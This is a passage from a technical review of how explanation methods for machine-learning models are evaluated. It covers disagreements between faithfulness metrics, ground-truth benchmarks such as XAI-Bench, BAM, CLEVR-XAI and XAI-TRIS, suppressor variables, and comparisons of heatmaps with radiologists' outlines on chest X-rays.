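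Later researchers have tried to test metrics against a standard. Shanklin and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues, who compared metrics by how often they scored faithful explanations above random ones. MetaQuantus, a framework by Hedström and colleagues, checks how a metric responds to two kinds of change. Minor noise should leave the scores and rankings almost the same, while a disruptive change should alter them. A metric that always returned the same number would pass the first test and fail the second. Passing both shows that a metric responds sensibly to these changes, but two metrics could pass and still give different explanations the higher score.

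### What a faithfulness test compares

Shanklin and colleagues give this kind of conflict a formal definition. Two metrics F and F′ are rank-non-equivalent if there is at least one model score s, input x and pair of explanations e and e′ for which

F ranks e above e′, and F′ ranks e′ above e.

Ties don't count as reversals. For the approved loan applicant, the deletion area with a replacement value of 0 ranks Shapley values above occlusion, while infidelity with single removals ranks occlusion higher, so these two metrics are rank-non-equivalent. The deletion areas with replacement values of 0 and 0.5 are also rank-non-equivalent, although researchers would usually call both "deletion". Because a single reversal is enough, the definition doesn't show how often two metrics disagree in practice.

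To locate the source of a disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues divide a faithfulness test into three components. The first is the set of comparisons, meaning the altered inputs on which the program runs the model and how often it uses each. An assessment rule then judges the model's response to each altered input, and an aggregation rule combines the judgments into one score. In symbols,

Faith(e) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

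where ν generates the comparisons ω, ℓ assesses each one, and 𝒜 combines the results. They rewrote eight existing metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The input after random perturbations | Squared error in the predicted fall, with a minus sign so that higher is better | Mean |
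| Faithfulness correlation | The input without random sets of features of one size | The actual fall, paired with the sum of the removed features' attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the selected features | The fall in the score | Only one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The selected features alone | The fall in the score, with a minus sign | Only one comparison |
| AOPC | The input after each removal step | The fall in the score | Mean |

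Changing one component of a score can change which explanation wins. On the loan model, with all seven possible removals, Shapley values have the lower infidelity under the usual squared error, at 0.036 against 0.071 for occlusion. But occlusion wins if the score instead counts how often each explanation predicts the fall in the model's output exactly, because it is right in five of the seven cases and Shapley values are right in three. Occlusion does worse under squared error because its two mistakes are large, and the count ignores the size of mistakes. A user might prefer squared error if approximate predictions are enough, and the count if they must be exact.

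The framework covers only tests that keep the model fixed and evaluate it by its outputs. It excludes ROAR because ROAR trains new models. It would also exclude a test of whether an explanation matches the network's internal computation. This second exclusion matters to anyone who wants an explanation to distinguish between two networks with identical outputs.

### The case of credit-denial notices

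Shanklin and colleagues use US credit-denial notices to show how the purpose of an explanation can settle some of these choices. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires these notices, and the official interpretation of its regulation requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The interpretation doesn't prescribe a method for selecting the reasons, and the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

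Shanklin and colleagues show that, for notices of a fixed length, the Wells Fargo ranking by Shapley values is equivalent to one faithfulness test. In this test, the program sets groups of the applicant's factors to the values in an approved reference profile and records how far the risk score falls. It then measures the correlation between those falls and the share of the notice's reasons in each group, using the group weights that produce Shapley values.

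The reference profile is a replacement value, and the purpose of a refusal notice gives a reason to prefer some profiles over others. The notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and should help the applicant see what fell short. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a profile close to the approval threshold. One of the regulation's examples compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The Wells Fargo researchers allow such a profile, but their illustration uses a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

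In the loan model, the reasons for a rejection depend on which applicant is used for comparison. An applicant with a good income, no steady job and no repayment record scores 0.1, and the lender approves scores of at least 0.5. Compared with an applicant who has all three features, this applicant loses 0.5 for the missing job and 0.3 for the missing repayment record, so a notice with two reasons lists both. Compared with an approved applicant who has an income and a job but no repayment record, this applicant lacks only the job. The second comparison is more useful because getting a job would raise the score to 0.6 and win approval, while a repayment record alone would raise it only to 0.4.

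The law doesn't specify how to treat factors that act together, such as the short credit history and heavy credit use that the Shapley ranking left off the notice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking has to justify defining "principal reason" as the factor with the largest share of the score difference. The mathematical properties of Shapley values don't justify that definition.

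### Limits on what attributions can reveal

Attributions may be unable to support some claims, whichever metric a researcher chooses. Bilodeau and colleagues proved several impossibility results for methods that are linear and whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for the baseline. A method is linear if the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

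The results also assume that the possible models are varied enough, which is easily true of neural networks. Under these conditions, someone who uses the attributions to predict whether a small change in a feature will raise or lower the score may do no better than guessing.

The loan model illustrates this if income is a scale from 0 to 1 and we add the term income × (1 − income) to the formula. The term is 0 at both ends of the scale, so the approved applicant still scores 0.9, and the Shapley values and integrated gradients are still 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3. If the applicant's income falls from 1 to 0.9, the original model's score falls to 0.85, but the altered model's score rises to 0.94. The attributions are identical for the two models, so nobody could predict the direction of the change from them.

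These are worst-case results, and there are several ways to avoid them. One is to restrict which models are allowed. If the lender requires that a higher income never lower the score, the altered formula is ruled out. Methods that lack at least one of the two properties can also avoid them. The plain gradient for income at the applicant's position is 0.5 for the original formula and −0.5 for the altered one, so it distinguishes the two. The simplest solution, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, is to define the question first and then run the model on the relevant inputs. A lender who wants to know the effect of a slightly lower income can enter 0.9 as the income.

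The results rule out using Shapley values as a general guide to how the model's output would change if the input changed, but they don't show that Shapley values are a wrong way to divide the 0.8 difference between the applicant and the baseline.

### Faulty metrics or open choices

One interpretation of this disagreement is that faithfulness is a single property that some metrics measure badly. Researchers who study reliability and unfamiliar inputs mostly take this view, and Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study in which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues judged some fidelity metrics too unreliable for real use. Shanklin and colleagues defend another interpretation, that the requirement to reflect the model accurately is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims. For example, an attribution of 0.25 for income could be a prediction about the effect of removing income,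 a share of the total score or a place in a ranking.

The loan model supports the second reading. Occlusion scores better on infidelity with single removals, while Shapley values score better on the deletion area. The model's formula is known and the calculations are exact, so measurement error can't explain this disagreement, and better software or more data would not resolve it.

But the second reading doesn't justify every metric, because some have faults that remain even after a researcher has decided what the explanation claims. A metric can give a high score to a blurred map because its mask happens to cover a solid block, or to an edge detector because the replacement colour leaves edges visible, and no plausible use of an explanation requires either. Tomsett and colleagues also found that the same deletion metric gave noticeably different results with average and random colours, with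 correlations across images between 0.57 and 0.77. A researcher who wants to find the pixels a prediction depends on, for example, has no obvious reason to prefer either colour.

A difference caused by the choice of replacement value can reflect a different question or an error. In a credit notice, the reference profile is part of the question, because a refused applicant can reasonably be compared with more than one profile. In a photograph, grey and black are usually both meant to represent missing information, so a difference between their results is an error. Shanklin and colleagues don't settle where to draw the line between these cases. They also analysed only metrics that judge a model by its outputs, so their conclusion doesn't settle the dispute with researchers who think a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal computation.

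A researcher can separate the two kinds of disagreement by first stating the claim being tested. If the claim is that removing income would lower this applicant's score by 0.5, the researcher can remove income and check, and any metric that contradicts the result is wrong for that purpose. If two metrics disagree because one removes features one at a time and the other removes several together, the researcher must decide which removals matter to the person receiving the explanation.

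## Experiments in which the correct explanation is known

Some researchers test explanation methods on data or models they have built themselves, so that they know in advance what a correct explanation should contain. This known explanation, called a ground-truth explanation, comes from the construction of the experiment instead of an expert's opinion. In most designs, the model runs only on ordinary inputs. Researchers still have to decide what counts as correct, and they have done so in different ways.

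### Data from a known distribution

XAI-Bench uses artificial tables of numbers. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) draw the features from a distribution they choose, often a Gaussian (bell-shaped) one in which every pair of features has the same correlation ρ. They compute the labels from the features using a rule, such as a weighted sum, then train an ordinary model on these data and explain its predictions.

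Researchers can compute Shapley values exactly when they know the distribution of the features. The calculation requires the model's average output over all inputs that share certain feature values with the case being explained. In a real dataset with thirty features, there may be no other record with the same values, so researchers can only approximate this average. They can calculate it if the features follow a known Gaussian distribution. For example, if two such features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the expected value of one is ρ times the observed value of the other.

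Liu and colleagues correlate each method's attributions with the true Shapley values, so a score of 1 means perfect agreement. They compute these values from the trained model, so the values remain valid even if the model learned the labelling rule badly. The table gives this correlation and two other metrics for a small neural network with ρ = 0.5. Faithfulness is the correlation between the attributions and the effect of removing each feature on its own. Monotonicity tests whether the features' effects follow the attribution ranking when features are added one at a time. Higher is better for all three metrics.

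| Method | Agreement with true Shapley values | Faithfulness | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.550 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.537 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.517 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.543 |
| Random numbers | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.525 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.000 | 0.535 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.562 |

The method breakDown agrees least with the true Shapley values but has the best monotonicity. This is stronger evidence of a problem with monotonicity than of any strength in breakDown, since random numbers get 0.525 and LIME does worse than random. Most methods also become less faithful as the features become more correlated, which a single real dataset would not reveal. LIME's score falls by as much as 90% when ρ reaches 0.99.

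SHAPR's lead over SHAP needs careful interpretation because the choice of reference gives SHAPR an advantage. SHAPR is a variant of SHAP that takes correlations between features into account, as the reference does, so it estimates the same quantity as the reference. SHAP treats the features as independent and therefore estimates a slightly different quantity. Liu and colleagues' library can also compute a reference that treats the features as independent, and SHAPR would lose this advantage if that reference were used.

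### Objects pasted into scenes

Nobody can write down the true distribution of images, so Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, require only knowing which of two models relies more on a given object. They build their benchmark, BAM, by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Its 100,000 images cover every combination of ten objects and ten kinds of scene. They train one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

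The pasted dog should matter to the object network and hardly at all to the scene network. Yang and Kim checked this before testing any explanations. When they removed the objects, the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%, while the object network's fell to 9.7%, about chance. When they greyed out the scenes, the object network's accuracy rose from 91.1% to 93.1%, while the scene network's fell to 9.8%.

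The model contrast score is the average attribution of the object's pixels in the object network minus their average attribution in the scene network, and a higher score is better. TCAV scored highest, closely followed by Grad-CAM. In a finer version of the test, a dog appears in every image of one scene class, then of two classes, and so on up to all ten. When only bamboo forests contain a dog, the network uses it as a clue, and removing it lowers accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When seven or more classes contain a dog, removing it makes little difference. The attributions that TCAV and Grad-CAM gave the dog declined as it became less important. Guided backpropagation highlighted the dog's edges almost regardless of how much the dog mattered, which fits its failure in the weight randomisation test.

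Yang and Kim also looked for false positives, meaning features that a method marks as important when they are not. They adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding the dog to a scene left the network's output almost unchanged, then checked whether the attribution of that area changed by more than 10%. For most methods, it changed by that much in over 80% of the images, the exceptions being Grad-CAM and plain gradients.

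This last test may be too strict. If the dog's head raises the score and its tail lowers it by the same amount, the dog has no net effect, but a correct explanation would mark the head as positive and the tail as negative. Yang and Kim keep only positive attributions, so the test would count the head as an error.

### Rendered scenes and questions

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) provides a reference at the level of single pixels. It uses computer-rendered pictures of spheres, cubes and cylinders on a plain grey surface, along with questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The rendering program records where every object is, so it can produce a mask of the pixels that belong to the sphere. The dataset contains 10,000 images, 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex questions.

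Their main score is relevance mass accuracy:

mass accuracy = (importance inside the mask) / (total importance)

The score is 1 if all the importance falls on the right object. A method doesn't have to cover the whole object, because a network may recognise a sphere from part of it.

Arras and colleagues tested ten methods on a network that answers 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored highest, at 0.85. LRP passes the network's output backwards through the layers and divides each neuron's share among its inputs according to what they contributed. Integrated gradients scored 0.71, SmoothGrad 0.60 and guided backpropagation 0.58. Grad-CAM had one of the two lowest scores.

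These are best-case figures, since Arras and colleagues chose the settings for each method that scored best against the masks. Integrated gradients reached 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline, but only 0.27 with a black image, which the method's inventors chose. A user with real photographs has no masks, so can't tune the settings this way.

Grad-CAM does very well in BAM and very badly in CLEVR-XAI. BAM averages the attributions over an object that takes up a third to a half of the scene, so a blurry map can still score well. CLEVR-XAI requires the importance to stay within the outline of a small object that may be touching another one. Guided backpropagation shows the opposite pattern, probably in part because it traces edges and the backgrounds in CLEVR-XAI have none. Knowing the correct explanation removes one source of disagreement between benchmarks, but many others remain.

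### Removable parts and planted patterns

In FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds, the reference importance of a body part is the change in the network's output when that part is removed. The generator can render the same bird without its beak, wings or tail, with a natural-looking background behind the missing part. If a network ignores beaks, their reference importance is 0, even if the designers expected beaks to matter. However, removing one part at a time is a form of occlusion, so when parts act jointly, occlusion values would be scored as correct and Shapley values as wrong.

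Other benchmarks use graphs, which consist of nodes connected by links. GraphXAI plants small motifs, such as a house-shaped group of nodes, in artificial graphs and makes the labels depend on them, so the motif is the reference explanation. B-XAIC (2025) does the same with real molecules, where the label may depend on whether the molecule contains a particular group of atoms. Explanations for molecules without the group are harder to score, because no atom is the reason for the answer "no" and a method that must assign importance somewhere cannot do so correctly.

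### Models built by hand

A network trained on data with a planted pattern may not learn that pattern. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, avoid this problem by setting every weight of a small convolutional network by hand instead of training it. The early layers detect patterns of 3 × 3 pixels, later layers combine these into concepts with the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, and the last layers combine the concepts into classes with the same operations. To get the reference explanation, they trace the influence of each pixel from the output back to the image.

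They score positive and negative contributions separately, which most benchmarks don't do. For pixels that raise the class score, guided backpropagation had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.76, and SmoothGrad had 0.70 and 0.77. For pixels that lower the score, their precision dropped to 0.44 and 0.47. A user could therefore put some trust in these methods to show which pixels support a prediction, but much less to show which pixels count against it.

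Even when every weight in the network is known, the reference explanation depends on a convention. In Brandt and colleagues' scheme, an AND passes its full influence to each input, while an OR divides its influence among the active inputs. The loan model's income and employment work like an AND, so the scheme would give each the full 0.5, as occlusion does, while Shapley values would give each 0.25. If either feature alone were enough to add the 0.5, the scheme would give each 0.25, as Shapley values would, and occlusion would give each 0. A method that computed exact occlusion or Shapley values would therefore lose points in one of the two cases.

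*XAI-Units* (2025) borrows the idea of a unit test from software engineering, a small check of one behaviour with a known result. The loan model's product of income and employment could serve as a unit test for interactions. Unlike an average over thousands of images, small tests show which kind of behaviour a method gets wrong. Some researchers apply the same approach to language models by planting known circuits in them.

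Sometimes the reference is itself an explanation method. Islam, Weber and colleagues, in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, a 2025 study of flight delays, generate artificial flight records that resemble confidential ones and train a model on them. To judge SHAP and LIME, they multiply each feature's value x by a fixed weight ω and scale the products so that they add up to the model's prediction ŷ:

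φⱼ = xⱼωⱼ × ŷ / Σ xₖωₖ

The researchers tested this reference by removing features and observing how the predictions changed, but the reference can still be wrong when features interact. The loan applicant who has an income and a repayment record but no job gets a score of 0.4. With equal weights, the reference would attribute 0.2 to each of the two features. The model gives this applicant nothing for income, so a correct explanation would lose points for attributing zero to it.

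### Suppressor variables

The sharpest disagreement about ground truth concerns features that help a model without telling it anything about the target directly. Suppose a cook wants to know how much flour is in a bowl. One scale reading gives the weight of the flour and the bowl together, and another gives the weight of the empty bowl. If z is the flour and d is the bowl, the features are

total = z + d

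bowl = d

Bowls and amounts of flour vary independently, so the bowl's weight alone gives no information about the amount of flour. Yet the best linear model is total − bowl, which equals z exactly. The bowl reading gets a coefficient of −1, equal in magnitude to the total's coefficient. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature.

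Suppose all weights are measured as differences from the average, so 0 is a typical reading. If the flour is 200 g above average and the bowl is 300 g above average, the total is 500 and the bowl is 300. With 0 as the replacement value, occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all assign 500 to the total and −300 to the bowl. In absolute value, the bowl gets 300 of the 800 units of importance, or 37.5%, even though it has no statistical relationship with the flour. This share approaches half as the bowl gets heavier.

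These attributions score perfectly on several faithfulness metrics. They add up to the model's output of 200, and they predict the effect of every removal, so their infidelity is 0. Retraining the model gives a similar result. If the flour and the bowl vary by the same amount, a new linear model without the bowl reading leaves half of the variation in flour unexplained, so the bowl would also score as important under ROAR.

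An activation pattern instead measures how each feature varies with the model's output, regardless of the weight the model gives it. The total varies with the output but the bowl doesn't, so the bowl gets 0. In earlier experiments with linear models, Wilming and colleagues found that explanations based on activation patterns were best at avoiding suppressors.

### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

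*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extends the question to neural networks. Its images are 64 × 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. In the simplest task, a T in the top left corner means one class and an L in the bottom right means the other. In another, the shapes vary in position and rotation. In a third, called XOR, every image contains both shapes, each lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether both are shaded the same way.

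The backgrounds are independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels alike, so a network can use a pixel beside the T to estimate the noise underneath and subtract it. The reference includes only the tetromino pixels, so any importance given to the pixel beside the T counts as an error.

Clark and colleagues compared 16 explanation methods with four baselines that ignore the model: two edge filters, random numbers and the image itself. They scored each by mass accuracy, which they call importance mass accuracy, and by how far the importance would have to move to cover the tetromino. No method was best overall, and the methods usually did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. With smoothed noise, one of the edge filters outperformed nearly all the methods on both the moving shapes and XOR.

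Clark and colleagues write in the abstract that popular methods are "often unable to significantly outperform" random baselines and edge detection. Their results section is more restrained, reporting that the baselines match or beat various methods in certain scenarios. They also urge caution about the moving shapes. To make the task learnable, they had to make the shapes stand out strongly, and an edge filter detects sharp shapes on a smooth background. This makes the filter's success less surprising, but a method with access to the network should still do at least as well.

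In *EXACT*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe a prototype online platform based on these images. Researchers upload the code of a new method, the platform runs it on hidden test data, and a leaderboard shows the scores. The team reports no new comparison of methods. It cites the earlier findings about random baselines as the reason for the platform and criticises other toolkits for relying on faithfulness metrics, which reward attributions to suppressors.

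### Explaining the data or explaining the model

Whether the methods failed on the smoothed noise depends on how the networks used the background. Clark and colleagues report that a linear classifier reached 89.7% accuracy on independent noise, when the shape made up 3% of the mixture, and 100% on smoothed noise, when it made up only 2%. One would expect higher accuracy despite the weaker signal if the classifier was using neighbouring pixels to cancel the noise. In that case, the heatmaps that highlighted the background were at least partly right about the classifier.

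Clark and colleagues don't deny that a model can benefit from suppressors, but they object to explanations that mark suppressors as important because these can mislead users. People usually expect a highlighted feature to be related to the outcome. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch of healthy tissue may infer that the patch has something to do with the disease, or may lose trust in a model that works properly. Clark and colleagues therefore require an important feature to have a statistical association with the target, or a link to it by construction.

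The opposing argument is that an explanation should show whatever the model uses, whether or not it is related to the target, because one purpose of explanations, according to Brandt and colleagues, is to find a network's quirks.

Suppose a lender wants to estimate applicants' basic pay from payslip data. One column shows basic pay plus a travel allowance and another shows the allowance alone, so the model subtracts the second from the first. The allowance by itself gives no information about basic pay, but if a clerk enters it too high, the applicant's score falls. An explanation that gave the allowance an importance of 0 would hide this error from the applicant. But any other value would mislead a researcher who wanted to know which facts about people go with high basic pay.

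Both sides are therefore right about different questions, and they can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the lender adds a column for home ownership that matches repayment history for every applicant, and the loan model ignores it. Suppose also that half of all applicants have a good history, independently of income and employment. A good history then raises an applicant's score by 0.15 compared with the average. Shapley values that treat the features as independent give history 0.15 and home ownership 0. Shapley values that account for the correlation give each 0.075, because knowing either one reveals the other.

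Liu and colleagues, following Chen and colleagues, call the version that treats features as independent "true to the model" and the other "true to the data". They recommend the first for explaining why a model led to a loan refusal, and the second for finding which genes influence the response to a drug.

| Feature | Related to the target by itself | Used by the model | Credit if explaining the data | Credit if explaining the model |
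|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel allowance (suppressor) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Home ownership (unused copy) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A tetromino in the XOR task | No | Yes | Depends on the definition | Yes |

"True to the data" still has more than one meaning. If flour and bowl weights follow Gaussian distributions with equal variance, the correlation-aware Shapley values are 225 for the total and −25 for the bowl. The bowl's value is much closer to 0 than −300 is, but it isn't 0, so even this explanation would be wrong under Clark and colleagues' standard.

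The XOR task also poses a problem for that standard. Light and dark Ts are each as common in one class as in the other, so the T alone doesn't indicate the class, just as the bowl alone doesn't indicate the amount of flour. In both cases the answer comes from combining two features. Yet the benchmark counts the T as important and would count the bowl as an error. The two cases differ on the second half of the requirement, the link by construction. The class determines how the program draws the T, whereas the amount of flour doesn't determine the bowl. This distinction is defensible, but it depends on how the data were produced, which can't be established from statistical association and isn't known for most real data.

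A benchmark can serve either purpose, as long as the purpose is stated. Low scores on XAI-TRIS are good evidence against reading a heatmap as showing what is related to the outcome, but weak evidence that the heatmap misrepresents the network.

### Whether the network uses the planted features

A planted pattern is a correct reference for explaining a model only if the model relies on it, and accuracy alone doesn't establish this. XAI-TRIS includes a classifier if it gets at least 80% of the test images right, which a network could do using only one arm of the T. Mass accuracy doesn't penalize a correct explanation of such a network, since importance on one arm still falls inside the mask, but it does penalize a correct explanation of a network that uses pixels outside the mask.

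EXACT states that the models should ideally learn only from the planted patterns but in practice also use suppressors. Its evidence that they use suppressors comes from the explanations themselves, which is circular in a benchmark meant to test whether those explanations are correct.

Arras and colleagues have a similar difficulty, because their check also relies on the methods under test. To test whether their network uses the pixels of the object in question, they restricted the evaluation to questions about colour and found that the scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02. Their argument from the design of the experiment is stronger. The colour of a sphere is visible only on the sphere, so a network that names it correctly almost every time must be using those pixels.

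Changing the input gives more direct evidence. Yang and Kim removed the objects and then the scenes, and FunnyBirds removes single parts. The same check would help with suppressors. A program could alter the noise beside the tetromino and record whether the output changes. If the output did change, an explanation that highlighted that area would correctly describe the network.

### More than one correct answer

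Some tasks have several defensible reference explanations even when the network behaves as intended. In the simplest XAI-TRIS task, the absence of a T in the top left corner is as informative as the presence of an L in the bottom right, so Clark and colleagues count both places as correct. They also point out that a network might recognise a shape by its outline. An explanation that highlights the outline rates lower on their distance score than one that highlights only part of the shape, although neither is obviously worse.

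For complex questions, CLEVR-XAI provides three masks, because Arras and colleagues found no unique way to define the relevant objects. Suppose that answering a question means finding a small brown sphere and then other objects of the same size. The narrowest mask contains only the sphere. A wider one adds the other small objects, and the widest adds everything selected at any step, including a large purple cylinder selected at one step because it is shiny. A method that scores well on only one mask has matched one account of how to answer the question.

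### From artificial data to real data

Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and knowing the correct explanation, which they try to reduce by imitating real datasets. For a set of wine ratings, they measured how the 11 chemical features vary together, generated artificial wines with the same correlations, and rated each one according to the most similar real wines. SHAPR's agreement with the true Shapley values was 0.945 on this data, close to the 0.930 on purely artificial data. But its ROAR score was 0.549, worse than the 0.698 for random numbers (higher is better). The imitation preserves the correlations between pairs of features but may lose more complicated relationships.

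Yang and Kim argue that simple tests are useful because a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one. This argument is strongest when the easy test poses the same kind of difficulty as the real task. Grad-CAM, for example, did poorly on small, crowded objects but well on large objects in photographs. Changing the network can matter as much as changing the images. Clark and colleagues found that the quality of explanations could differ greatly between two networks that both solved the moving-shapes task, so a method's score on one network is a poor guide to its score on another.

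One dataset planned for EXACT adds artificial lesions to real brain scans from a collection of 1,007 healthy adults. The network has to tell round lesions from irregular ones, and the reference explanation is the exact area of each lesion. The class depends on the lesion's shape, but the reference treats pixels inside the lesion the same as those on its edge.

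## Comparisons of explanations with expert knowledge

Researchers use expert knowledge to evaluate explanations of real data, such as brain scans, because they can't be certain where a lesion is unless they added it themselves. Experts outline the part of an image that shows a disease, or write down which features go with which outcome, and a program computes how closely an explanation matches. The score measures plausibility. It may also indicate faithfulness, depending on what else the researchers know about the model.

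### Scoring a heatmap against an expert's outline

The pointing game uses only the highest point of a saliency map. If that point lies inside the region the expert outlined, it counts as a hit, and

hit rate = number of hits / number of cases

A higher rate is better. The map doesn't have to cover the whole region.

The stricter measure is overlap. A program first turns the heatmap into a region by keeping the pixels above a threshold, then computes the intersection over union (IoU):

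IoU = area inside both regions / area inside at least one of them

The IoU is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose an expert outlines 100 pixels and the heatmap highlights 400, including 80 of the expert's. Together the regions cover 420 pixels, so the IoU is 80 / 420, or 0.19. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* (2025) adds two ratios that help explain a low score. Coverage accuracy is the shared area divided by the area of the expert's region, which is 0.8 here. Coverage precision is the shared area divided by the highlighted area, which is 0.2. The heatmap covers most of the expert's region, so the IoU is low mainly because the heatmap also highlights 320 pixels outside it.

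The score also depends on how the experts' knowledge is turned into an image region. For *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice* (2025), two experienced radiologists and two residents marked vertebral fractures on 27 X-rays. The researchers merged the four sets of markings with STAPLE, an algorithm that gives more weight to readers it estimates to be more reliable. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* (2026) uses outlines of the lungs instead of the disease, so a heatmap can score well by highlighting healthy lung tissue.

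*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used eye-tracking data from five radiologists. By one of its metrics, the agreement between saliency maps and the radiologists' gaze was comparable to the agreement among the radiologists. But radiologists also look at places to rule out a disease, so a gaze map doesn't necessarily show the reasons for a diagnosis.

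### Radiologists and heatmaps on chest X-rays

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022) used both the hit rate and the IoU. The study's networks detected ten findings, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a medical device, in images from CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. The networks had learned only from labels for whole images, not from outlines of the findings.

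Saporta and colleagues tested seven explanation methods: Grad-CAM, the related methods Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. They tested three of these on three network architectures and the other four on one. Each test used an ensemble of 30 networks.

Two radiologists outlined the findings on the test images, and their outlines served as the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Comparing their annotations with the reference gave a human benchmark, which is fairer than a perfect score because radiologists disagree about where a finding ends. Their average IoU was only 0.720 even for an enlarged heart, the finding on which they agreed most.

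All seven methods did worse than the radiologists. The best combination, Grad-CAM with the DenseNet121 network, had an average IoU across the ten findings that was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%) and an average hit rate that was 29.4% lower (15.0% to 43.2%).

The averages combine findings with very different results. Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% higher for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. However, Grad-CAM's hit rate wasn't significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding.

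Grad-CAM did worst on small, elongated or irregular findings. One likely reason is that its heatmap is a grid of 14 × 14 cells stretched over an image of about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, so each cell is more than 140 pixels wide. For example, the networks detected medical devices, which include thin tubes and wires, almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.969 (a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Yet Grad-CAM's IoU for devices was 0.163 and its hit rate was 0.357.

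These figures include only images in which the network had correctly detected the finding. Saporta and colleagues excluded the others because the radiologists had been told which findings were present, and including the errors would have penalised heatmaps for the network's misdiagnoses. In a separate analysis that included the errors, IoU tended to be higher when the network was more confident, but the correlation across all findings was only 0.285.

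### A network that adds up its own explanation

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, used the same radiologists' outlines to evaluate a network with a built-in explanation. MedicalPatchNet divides an X-ray into 64 square patches and scores each patch for every finding without using the others. The score for the whole image is the average

Z = (1/64) × Σ zᵢ

where zᵢ is the score of patch i. A standard function then converts Z into a probability. The explanation is a map of the patch scores, so it shows exactly how much each patch contributed, though not what the network recognised inside the patch. On the ten findings, MedicalPatchNet had an AUROC of 0.907, against 0.908 for EfficientNetV2-S, an ordinary network of the same type that processes the whole image at once.

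The table compares two versions of the MedicalPatchNet map with three methods applied to EfficientNetV2-S. Higher scores are better throughout. The radiologists' hit rate in the earlier study was 0.814.

| Explanation | Hit rate | IoU, including errors | IoU, correct detections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch scores | 0.485 | 0.056 | 0.164 |
| Patch scores × predicted probability | 0.471 | 0.069 | 0.168 |
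| Grad-CAM | 0.376 | 0.052 | 0.227 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.325 | 0.054 | 0.238 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.303 | 0.049 | 0.215 |

A different method performs best in each column. The middle column includes false alarms, where the map highlights a region although the finding is absent, and misses, where the finding is present but the map highlights nothing. In both cases the IoU is 0. Wienholt and colleagues consider this column particularly relevant for clinicians, who most need reliable visual feedback when the network is wrong.

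That argument is weaker for false alarms, because a useful map of a false alarm also gets 0. In one of the study's examples, the network wrongly diagnosed pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, from an X-ray. All four methods highlighted a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. The maps revealed that the network was using the tube as a shortcut, but the experts had no pneumothorax to outline, so the maps had nothing to overlap with.

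The comparison changes the network as well as the explanation method, so MedicalPatchNet's higher hit rate may mean that its maps are better explanations, or that the network itself relies more on the regions that radiologists outline. Some of the results are based on few cases. For pneumothorax, for example, the patch scores had a hit rate of 0.794, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 1.

### Counting differences from an experts' graph

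Outlines apply to single images, but experts can also supply general knowledge. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues evaluated X-NeSyL, their method for classifying monuments, with a graph based on art historians' knowledge. The graph links 14 architectural elements to the four styles in which they are typical. For example, a horseshoe arch belongs to the Hispanic-Muslim style, and a rounded arch to both Renaissance and Baroque.

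Their metric is called SHAP GED, after the graph edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one graph into another. The program builds a graph from the explanation of each photograph and compares it with the experts' graph:

1. It computes a SHAP value for every combination of element and style.
2. If an element is present and its value for a style is positive, the program links the two.
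3. If an element is absent and its value is negative, the program also links them, because the absence counted against the style.
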